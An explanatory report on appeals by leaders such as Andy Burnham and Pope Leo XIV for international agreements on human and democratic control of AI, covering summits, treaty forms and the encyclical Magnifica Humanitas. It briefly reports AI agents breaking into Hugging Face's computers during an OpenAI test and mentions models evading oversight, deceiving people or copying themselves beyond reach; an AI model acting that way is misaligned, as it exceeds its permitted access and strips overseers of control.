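# Calls by religious and political leaders for international agreements to keep AI under human and democratic control

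## What leaders are asking for, and how states make commitments

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of the House of Commons that nations must urgently agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of artificial intelligence (AI). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham's aim for that year is a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

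In an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, Pope Leo XIV appealed to governments about the control of AI. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led more than twenty leaders in a call to keep AI under human control. The next day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used his farewell address to world leaders to ask for "responsible pacing", according to *Statement* (2026) by Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. Pacing means slowing or staging AI development so that safeguards can keep up. President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In a post that month, quoted in an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

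### Frontier AI, human control and democratic control

Most of these appeals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot, and a general-purpose one can write software, answer medical questions and look for weaknesses in a computer network. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the leading models. Governments agreed on a similar definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Their definition covers models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could cause harm.

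This definition refers to "today", so the models it covers change as the technology advances. A model at the frontier in 2023 has long since fallen behind it. The term therefore never goes out of date, but a rule that relies on it has no fixed cutoff. A capability threshold provides one. It is a level of measured ability in a model, for instance at helping someone make a biological weapon, at which agreed duties or consultations begin.

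Human control means that people can direct an AI system, see when it goes wrong, and stop or correct it. These abilities can fail separately. An operator with a working off switch has little control if nobody notices the system misbehaving, and even perfect monitoring is little help once the system has copied itself to a computer the operator cannot reach.

Democratic control, as distinct from human control, means that the people affected by AI decide, through elected and accountable institutions, how companies and governments develop and use it. Suppose a government that holds no free elections uses an AI system to read its citizens' messages and pick out dissidents. Officials choose what the system looks for, review its mistakes and can shut it down within a minute. The system is fully under human control but not under democratic control, because the citizens had no say in its use and cannot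 vote the officials out. There can also be democratic control without human control, for example if an elected parliament follows proper procedure in voting to deploy a system that its engineers cannot reliably stop.

Leaders often ask for both human and democratic control without distinguishing between them. *The artificial intelligence we want*, by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), summarises UN debates from September 2025. In those debates, President Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa of Portugal spoke about military AI and called human control a responsibility that nobody can delegate. The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, objected instead to powerful technology in the hands of "private interests or authoritarian states". Burnham's central principle concerns humans in general, but he added that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

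Whether an agreement promises human control or democratic control of AI affects which states can sign it. A one-party state can promise human control without changing how it governs, but promising democratic control would call its own political system into question. The Bletchley Declaration, which China joined, mentions human rights but not democracy. A text from the Seoul summit six months later mentions protecting "democratic values", but only ten countries and the European Union adopted it, and China was not one of them. In summit documents, "democratising" AI usually means giving more people and countries access to AI tools, which need not give voters any power.

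### From principles to treaties

Governments can make commitments in several ways. The weakest is a statement of principles, which briefly sets out what should be true without specifying who must do what by when. Burnham's four guardrails (control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI as a force for good) are principles at this stage. So are the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

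A political declaration is a text that leaders endorse but that creates no legal duty. A government that ignores one may lose some reputation, but no other state can take it to court. Readers can usually tell a declaration from a treaty by its verbs. In a treaty, states agree that they "shall" do something, while in a declaration they "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve", often with a qualifier that leaves each state free to judge for itself. At Bletchley, for example, states resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI.

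Agreed standards are more exact. A standard specifies, for example, which tests a developer runs before releasing a model or how quickly it reports an accident, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer complied. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI is an earlier, looser example. Such texts are voluntary unless a national law, a contract or a treaty requires people to follow them. They rank above declarations here because they are more precise, though a head of government's signature on a vaguer text may carry more political weight.

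The strongest form of commitment is a treaty, which is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. Governments first sign the agreed text, which signals support and obliges them not to undermine the treaty's purpose, but does not yet require them to carry out its terms. A state then formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, and in many countries the legislature must approve first. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, usually a set number of ratifications, and then binds only the states that have ratified it.

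These steps can take decades or fail altogether. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but its Senate rejected it three years later. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including the United States, have ratified it, so the Senate's vote held it up for every country. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024.

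An agreement's strength depends on more than its legal form. A binding treaty with vague duties may change less than a voluntary standard that companies follow, and even a precise duty has little effect if nobody can see who breaks it. Whether an agreement is binding is therefore a separate question from verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement.

### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

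Between 2023 and early 2026 governments held four large summits on AI. All four produced political declarations.

The first summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined the declaration, including the United States and China but not Russia. New Zealand joined a year later. They acknowledged that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by design or by accident, and named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human intent as one source of danger. They made modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write domestic policies while accepting that national approaches may differ, support an international research network, and meet again in 2024. They said that the companies building the most powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and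 encouraged them to be open about their plans.

On the second day, a smaller group made up of ten countries, the European Union and AI companies went further. They agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models for national security and safety risks, in a statement that the UK government (2023) published separately. China did not take part.

The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, split the same way. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects its texts. The ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing statement adopted a leaders' declaration and a plan to link their AI safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union then signed a statement that came closer to a rule than anything agreed at Bletchley. They committed to working with companies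 and researchers to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They said the relevant abilities might include giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. They also listed an ability or tendency to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without human permission.

China sent a delegation and discussed areas for joint work, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but The Independent reported that it did not sign the ministers' statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of signatories. Sixteen companies, at least one of them Chinese, made separate voluntary promises at Seoul. The main one was to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models.

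The ministers hoped to have threshold proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, but by then the subject had shifted. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applied only to civil uses of AI. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes its signatories' pledge of an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to the technology. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories, and this time China signed.

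The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration, for opposite reasons. DW reported that a spokesman for Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security. Taken at face value, this means Britain thought the declaration did too little. According to CSIS, the United States objected to the emphasis on multilateral action and on inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

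The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, brought both countries back. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations signed the New Delhi Declaration. Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal, later put the total at 91 in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, so the number may have grown after the summit closed. ThePrint (2026) listed the United States, China, Britain and Russia among the signatories. Nearly everyone could sign because the declaration required very little of them. Its seven headings ranged from wider access to AI resources to economic growth and secure systems, and the initiatives it mentioned, such as pooling research capabilities, were voluntary. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged that the week produced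 a lot of investment but few binding commitments.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, but their duties did not grow. China declined to sign the most specific promise of the four summits, the Seoul thresholds.

### Why the appeals multiplied in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test that OpenAI was running. Until then, readers could take the Seoul ministers' words about evading oversight as a description of some future model. In September a scientific panel set up by the UN warned, with this case in mind, that existing safeguards were "unravelling". People inside the industry also reported that AI was speeding up its own development. According to a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (*Today's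 AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), Burnham told the committee that people in the leading laboratories had themselves become worried about the acceleration and the lack of guardrails. He added that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months together. Reports also rise when victims grow quicker to suspect AI, but he received this figure in the same weeks as the warnings from the laboratories.

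Burnham was most alarmed by the prospect of AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Much of the work of making a new model is writing software, designing experiments and reading the results. When existing models do some of that work, a company can finish the next model sooner. If the new model is better at the work, it takes on a larger share, and the cycle repeats. It is unclear how fast this cycle could run, because new models also need chips, electricity and time for experiments to finish, which faster programming does not provide.

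Problems for human control start well before the cycle is complete. Each time a model takes over a researcher's task, there is one less occasion for a person to read the code or question an odd result, and shorter gaps between models leave less time to test each one. A developer might keep every formal power to stop its system but no longer understand the system well enough to know when to stop it.

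In a letter that Burnham read out in part, the AI Security Institute said that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement. It used nearly the same words about its broader conclusion, that on the present course capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham went further, saying the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributed that phrase to the letter, but the transcript shows it was his own. The report also quoted a firmer statement from the institute, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially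 more capable systems.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because the companies hold the best evidence. Byrne complained at the hearing that Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. This was a form of pacing, but one company chose it and set the terms. Burnham hopes to bring G20 leaders to agreement, but they do not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

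## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and his appeals to governments

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), runs to nearly 43,000 words. Its main theme is AI, but it also has long passages on war, work and diplomacy. An encyclical is one of the highest forms of teaching a pope can give the Church's 1.4 billion members, according to *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Spokesman-Review. Governments have no legal duty to follow an encyclical.

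Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII argued that the state should protect factory workers by law. By choosing the anniversary, Leo XIV presented AI, like industrialisation, as a change that governments have to respond to.

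Leo published the encyclical on 25 May and gave an address to launch it, which no pope had done before, according to The Irish Times' *Pope Leo urges new rules to 'disarm' artificial intelligence* (2026). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also spoke. He said that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and he asked for informed critics who would tell the laboratories when they were failing. His admission carries some weight because it goes against his company's interest, although Anthropic also benefits from its reputation as the ethical AI company.

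### Companies, governments and the choice of values

Leo XIV starts his argument in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) by noting that states used to direct most innovation, whereas the main drivers today are private and often transnational (paragraph 5). Their resources and capacity to act, he writes, "surpass those of many Governments". In paragraph 95 he applies this to AI, saying that companies now hold more power over it than states do.

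For most countries the claim is hard to dispute. The government of Kenya, for example, cannot inspect a frontier model that a company trains in California, let alone order changes to it. The claim is less true of the United States. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) noted that Anthropic was in a legal battle with the Trump administration at the time of the launch, and The Irish Times linked the dispute to the company's opposition to the use of its technology in surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company that has to fight its own government in court is still subject to state power. The imbalance that Leo describes is therefore partly between companies and governments, and partly between the few governments that have such companies on their territory and all the others.

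His remedy begins with political measures. In paragraph 106 he asks for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review. These demands depend on one another. A law on dangerous models does little if the regulator knows only what the company chooses to report, and independent inspectors need laws that oblige someone to fix the faults they find.

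In paragraph 107, Leo argues that "alignment", an answer AI developers often give, is not enough if only a few people choose the values. Alignment means making an AI system act on the aims and values that people intend. Even a perfectly aligned system, which never deceived its users or pursued a goal of its own, would reliably carry out the values of whoever had chosen them. Companies already make such choices. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and each company decides what its own document contains. Successful alignment would help with human control, but Leo is asking here for something closer to democratic control.

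In remarks that appear in TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV*, Leo also asked whether people would still be able to control these machines in future, and whether humanity might become the victim of its own inventions. He then turned immediately to the large economic and technological players that the state struggles to control. He is less concerned about machines escaping all human control than about a few people using them to dominate the rest.

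Also in paragraph 107, Leo asks for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". This is the most direct demand on governments in his discussion of AI outside war. He does not specify who would decide that development had become too fast, or how they would measure it. If one country acted alone, it would slow only the companies within its jurisdiction, and their competitors elsewhere would gain. Leo's request therefore supports the case for an international agreement, even though the paragraph is about politics in general.

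### What it means to "disarm" AI

Most newspapers picked out the word "disarm", which Leo uses in paragraph 110. His demand extends beyond weapons, but he is not asking people to give up the technology. In his launch address he compared AI with nuclear technology, which can be used for bombs or for electricity, and said that AI must be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion, and death". O Dia's *'Máquinas são ferramentas, não pessoas', diz papa Leão XIV* (2026) summarises the encyclical's purpose as preventing AI from dominating human beings. Leo writes in paragraph 4 that technology is not in itself a force opposed to humanity and has been part of human history from the start.

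Disarming AI in this sense covers much of civilian life, so a ban on killer robots would meet only a small part of Leo's appeal. The Spokesman-Review reported that he wants less intense competition between AI companies and does not want ownership of AI data left solely in private hands. He also asks policymakers to protect workers' rights and keep children safe from the technology.

The nuclear comparison conveys Leo's intention better than it shows how anyone would carry it out. Inspectors can separate civilian from military nuclear work, to a useful degree, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which they can measure and account for. AI has no such material, and a model that helps engineers find and repair a weakness in a hospital's network can find the same weakness for an attacker. Governments that wanted to disarm AI would have to regulate how people use a model,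 who has access to it and how fast companies build the next one, all of which are harder to observe than a stock of uranium.

### Lethal force and a shared framework

Leo is more exact about weapons. Paragraphs 198 to 200 concern decisions to kill, including those made by autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. He writes, "The decision to use lethal force cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes", a sentence that Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes. He requires "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

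Those three adjectives set a higher standard than having a person in the chain of command. An officer might, for example, approve targets from a list drawn up by software, with a few seconds for each. The officer could refuse a target and so has some control, but that control is hardly effective without time to check the software's reasons. An officer who approves every entry out of habit is also barely aware of making a decision. This arrangement would fail Leo's standard, although a ban limited to fully autonomous weapons would allow it.

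David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, welcomed the encyclical in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* and argued that it closely echoes established principles of international law. If he is right, governments that reject Leo's position on weapons cannot easily dismiss it as a religious preference, though they may reply that existing law already covers the matter and they need no new agreement.

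In paragraph 200 of the encyclical, Leo calls for a shared international framework, which is the closest the encyclical comes to asking for a treaty. A framework could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of agreed standards, so governments would still have to choose its form. He makes the request in a passage on weapons, and a government could accept it in full while refusing international rules for the civilian models he discusses in earlier chapters.

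In paragraphs 201 to 203, he then turns to the crisis of multilateralism, in which states settle common problems together through shared rules and bodies such as the UN. The crisis makes his request harder to fulfil, because the institutions that would have to produce a framework are the ones he describes as failing. The rest of the closing chapter is about repairing the conditions for agreement, and it contains little that could be used as treaty text. Leo writes about calmer public language, justice, the perspective of victims, dialogue and the need for diplomacy, and he ends with prayer and hope.

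The two biblical stories that open the encyclical suggest the kind of cooperation Leo favours. At Babel the builders had "a single language, a single technology, a single direction", and the project collapsed. Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section and coordinating their work, rather than imposing a solution from above. Leo seems to want many institutions with their own tasks inside common rules, and he does not endorse a single world authority over AI. This fits the older Catholic principle of subsidiarity, under which decisions belong at the lowest level that can handle them.

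### Francis's request for a binding treaty

Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, was more explicit about the legal form an agreement should take. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he urged the community of nations to adopt a "binding international treaty" to regulate the development and use of AI. The treaty would cover civilian as well as military systems, and Francis wanted it to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm.

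Six months later Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. He called AI an "exciting and fearsome tool" and said that no machine should ever decide to end a human life (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). He asked the leaders to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and eventually to ban their use. On AI in general, he spoke of ethical principles that different cultures could share and of the duty of politics to create the conditions for good use, but he did not press the leaders for the treaty.

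An encyclical carries more authority in Catholic teaching than a World Day of Peace message, so Leo has given the subject more weight while asking for something less definite. This may be because encyclicals are meant to last and usually leave legal instruments to others. A change in US policy may also have contributed. In early 2024 the United States still backed international texts on AI safety, but by 2026 its president opposed any international scheme to govern the technology. A general request for a framework is harder for a reluctant government to reject, though it also gives a willing one fewer specific commitments to agree to.

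### The appeals from July to October 2026

Leo returned to the subject repeatedly after May, and his demands on governments became more concrete in the autumn. On 8 July the Vatican sent a message to the AI for Good Global Summit, a UN-backed meeting in Geneva, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Tells UN* (2026). The summit was separate from the UN's own dialogue between governments on AI that month. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State and chief diplomat, signed the message, according to The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026). It presented the encyclical as the result of listening to people who work with AI, and called for more such dialogue. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* emphasised the Holy See's support for international cooperation.

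In his August *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (2026), Leo XIV called AI one of the defining questions of the age and asked the legislators to guide innovation by law and strengthen democratic institutions. That month he also warned that AI could become a form of "economic colonialism", as Gioino reported in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (2026). The phrase extends his argument about private power to relations between countries. A state that depends on foreign companies for its schools' software or its hospitals' diagnoses may remain formally independent but lose much of its say over how those services work.

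On 21 September Leo sent a short message to AI4Peace, a conference in Rome, asking for AI systems that serve the dignity of each person and strengthen the bonds of the human family, according to Antena 3's *Papa Leon cere dezvoltarea unor noi sisteme AI*. Four days later he gave his first speech to an international organisation, at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, according to Aleteia's *À l'Unesco, Léon XIV défend la dignité de la vie humaine* (2026). He urged governments not to give up on multilateralism, but much of the speech concerned young people. Boursorama's *A l'Unesco, le pape appelle à la protection des jeunes* (2026) reports that he told representatives of UNESCO's 194 member states that children's vulnerability must never become a pretext for exploitation, and that without a common ethical foundation more channels of communication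 would only spread more falsehood.

The most specific appeal came on 30 October, at a Vatican meeting of AI researchers. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the Vatican on bioethics, organised it with the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Aguirre heads. Leo told the researchers that the principles for guiding AI are already known, but the institutions to put them into practice are missing, according to Mint's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, an Associated Press report. He called creating them the "most urgent" task and said they should provide common standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain a remedy for harm.

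This goes further than paragraph 200. A right to challenge a decision and obtain a remedy implies a body that can hear complaints and order remedies. No international body of that kind exists for someone in Peru harmed by a model built in California. Leo did not say whether he wanted a new organisation or a larger role for an existing one, but he gave governments a list of functions they could use to judge any proposal.

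His premise that the principles are known is only partly true. Governments have repeatedly endorsed words such as "human control" and "safe" in declarations, but they agree much less on what the words require, as the split over the Seoul thresholds showed. An institution with real powers would have to decide what they require in individual cases, and governments that have avoided the disagreement in their declarations would face it again when writing the institution's statutes.

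Speaking about military use, Leo also said that someone whose name a system puts on a target list or into a border-control database risks being "reduced to a mere data point", according to *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that campaigns in support of the Pope. Silverman reported that Leo encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". This is much closer to a treaty request than his position on frontier AI, because the Pope was asking for a prohibition in a forum that could begin negotiating one.

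### Legal personhood for machines

In the same address, Leo rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, the status that allows companies to own property, make contracts and be taken to court. He objected that granting AI personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity", as quoted in Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*.

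He gave two reasons. The first is that machines have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know love or friendship from within. The second is that if an AI agent is a legal person and does damage, its maker can say that the agent is liable, and the agent may own nothing with which to pay. A reader can accept either reason without the other. For example, someone who thinks that some future AI might have feelings can still accept the argument about liability.

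The European Parliament raised that second possibility in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, so that they could pay for the damage they caused. With compulsory insurance, this status might compensate victims faster than a long dispute over which programmer or operator was at fault. Company law offers a partial precedent, since courts can sometimes hold directors liable as well as the company. But it also shows the danger, because owners regularly use companies with few assets to limit what they have to pay. Leo's objection is stronger if personhood would replace the maker's liability than if it would add to it.

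The question also matters for international agreements. States can make rules for developers because developers have addresses, bank accounts and managers. If a company could shift responsibility to its own software, states would find it much harder to hold the company to those rules.

### The Holy See in international law

Unlike most religious leaders, the Pope can sign treaties, because the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is a subject of international law in its own right. It is distinct from Vatican City, the tiny state that provides its territory. The Holy See has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states and has been a permanent observer at the UN since 1964. Its representatives can speak in General Assembly debates but cannot vote.

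The Holy See's position can be stronger in treaty negotiations. It is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states are discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. It therefore has the same right to speak and object in the Geneva talks as the other parties. It also took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

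The Holy See's signature has little practical effect on AI, since the Vatican trains no frontier models and has no army that might use autonomous weapons. It can offer access and, occasionally, mediation. Argentina and Chile, which had come close to war over islands in the Beagle Channel, accepted papal mediation and signed a peace treaty at the Vatican in 1984. Both countries were largely Catholic and had asked for help. Neither condition holds for the United States and China. The Holy See has diplomatic relations with Taiwan but not with the People's Republic of China, so it has no embassy in Beijing, one of the two capitals that matter most for frontier AI.

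### Whether the appeal would stay symbolic

In paragraph 194, Leo writes that the treaty banning nuclear weapons risks remaining symbolic unless the nuclear powers take part, and his own proposal could face the same problem. The Holy See was among the first to ratify the treaty, in September 2017. The treaty has been in force since 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

The same reasoning applies to frontier AI. If a hundred states without frontier developers ratified a treaty on human control, but the United States and China stayed out, the treaty would not bind the governments with direct authority over most of the leading companies, and new models would be released on the same schedule as before. By Leo's own standard, then, his framework needs the United States and China, the two governments least likely to be persuaded by a papal letter.

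The outlook is somewhat better for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can keep its arsenal without selling anything to the states that disapprove of it, but AI companies want customers everywhere, so a large group of countries could set conditions for access to their markets. Leo also writes for people who work in the industry or use its products, and some of them can act before any government does.

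Bans can also influence countries that never join. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, yet the legal trade in those mines nearly disappeared. But in 2025 five European members, including Finland and Poland, decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. They abandoned a norm that had held for more than 25 years because they believed their survival was at stake, and many officials in Washington and Beijing already see AI as a matter of national survival.

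### Critics, the White House and "realism"

Some of the best-known attacks on Leo came from technology investors and contained little argument. In November 2025, six months before the encyclical, Leo asked technologists to build with moral discernment, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking picture that he later deleted. In June 2026, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, said that the Pope was "working for the Chinese Communists". Letters from Leo, whose author firmly supports the Pope, reports both episodes.

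Thiel's charge is absurd if he meant it literally, but it is close to a serious worry that public moral pressure affects the United States more than China. An American pope can influence Catholic voters, company employees and members of Congress in the United States, while the Chinese government controls the press and supervises the Catholic Church on its territory. If Leo's appeal slowed American laboratories but not Chinese ones, it would change who leads in AI without making anyone safer. Leo would have to answer that he is asking for common rules. That is a fair account of what he wrote, but he did not make his call for politics to slow things down conditional on rivals slowing down too.

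President Trump's quarrel with the Pope was over matters other than AI. After Leo criticised his crackdown on immigration and the war against Iran, Trump called him "weak" on crime and "terrible" on foreign policy, O Dia reported. Leo replied that he was not afraid of Trump. The encyclical widened the disagreement by calling the theory of just war "now outdated", because members of the administration, including Vice President JD Vance, had used that theory to defend the war. On AI, Trump wants neither international governance nor a slower pace, and in September he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

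Another objection to Leo's argument about who chooses the values is that cardinals elect the pope and Catholics do not vote on doctrine. Leo wants elected governments to have more say over AI, but he also holds that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's vote. At UNESCO, shortly after the French parliament had passed a law on assisted dying, he insisted that human dignity remains intact in sickness and at the end of life. He would presumably object in the same way if a parliament voted to let machines decide whom to kill. He sees democratic control as a protection against domination by the few, but with limits that a secular democrat might not accept.

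In paragraph 205, under the heading "A supposed political realism", Leo addresses people who call such hopes unrealistic. Later in the chapter, he recommends "a healthy realism". In international relations, realism is the view that states have no authority above them to keep them safe, so each must rely on its own strength and be suspicious of its rivals' promises. On this view, neither the United States nor China will slow its AI companies for the sake of a moral principle.

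Leo objects that people who think this way help to produce the world they claim to describe. He writes of a "violent culture of power" in which peace is no longer seen as a responsibility but as a "fragile interval between conflicts". If each government is certain that the other will race, both will race, and each will take the other's conduct as proof that it was right. In October he made the same point about technology, saying that the future of AI is "not pre-determined".

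Leo's appeals have some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, when each had thousands of warheads ready for use against the other, so governments that deeply distrust each other can still reach an agreement. But those two governments could count each other's missile silos from satellites. Moral argument may persuade rival leaders that they ought to limit AI, but each would still need a way to check what the other is training.

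## Appeals from other religious leaders

Many religious leaders besides the Pope have spoken about AI, and most of them have asked governments for less than he has. Their appeals often don't distinguish between three requests: ethical conduct, which a company can adopt on its own; national law, which one country's legislature can pass; and agreement among states, which needs the consent of a rival power. Few of the appeals call for an international agreement.

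### Ethical conduct by developers

The Pontifical Academy for Life drew up the Rome Call for AI Ethics, the text with the widest religious support, and signed it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They also wanted AI to have aims beyond "greater profit or the gradual replacement of people in the workplace" (quoted in Cyprus Mail's *For Pope Leo, the risk of an AI apocalypse*, 2026).

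The Rome Call mainly asks designers to build ethical principles into AI systems from the start, an approach its supporters call "algorethics". It also favours regulation of high-risk uses such as facial recognition, but it does not call for an agreement between states. Signing places little burden on a company, because nobody inspects the signatories or penalises them for falling short.

Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Call at the Vatican in January 2023. The Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, signed for the Anglicans in April 2024. The largest ceremony took place in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024. Eleven religions took part and sixteen new signatories joined, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The new signatories included followers of Buddhism, Shinto, Confucianism, Hinduism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith, according to Religions for Peace Japan's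 *AI Ethics for Peace*.

The Holy See Press Office noted that 85 percent of the world's people identify with a religion, and concluded that the Call now represents "most people on the planet". Sixteen signatures are not enough to support that conclusion, because nobody consulted the believers, and Buddhism and Hinduism have no central authority that could sign for all their followers. The ceremony still had some diplomatic value, since an Israeli rabbi, Eliezer Simcha Weiss, and a leading Muslim scholar from the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, both took part nine months into the war in Gaza.

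The organisers also presented a Hiroshima Appeal, which Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* says was addressed to world leaders. It asked governments to end armed conflicts by peaceful means. The organisers' only request about AI was that people use it for good.

Newer statements from Asian traditions seldom contain specific requests to governments. A Hindu appeal from the summer of 2026, ABP Live's *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, warns of technologies whose effects "could transcend borders", but its proposal is a permanent alliance of religions. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) lists religious work on AI up to February of that year. Its Buddhist entries are a dialogue at the Mind & Life Institute, which has links to the Dalai Lama, and a research network called the Buddhism & AI Initiative. Its Sikh entries include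 a consultation about faults in AI-generated religious content. A former general secretary of the body that runs the main Sikh shrines went further and signed a Future of Life Institute statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most mental tasks.

### National law and the American churches

As early as 2019, about 65 American evangelicals endorsed a statement of principles on AI, Christianity Today (2019) reported. Four years later the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. In it, delegates called on "civic, industry, and government leaders" to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. Their appeal covered both ethical conduct and law, but they did not request an agreement among states.

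In June 2026, Southern Baptist leaders released a third text, the Brentwood Statement. The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026) describes it as guidance for churches on using AI in their work. The National Association of Evangelicals, which represents many other evangelical churches, has focused on legislation and wants "wise and ethical policies at both state and federal levels". It issued a policy statement on AI in autumn 2026, according to Mint's *AI has a god problem stretching from the Vatican*.

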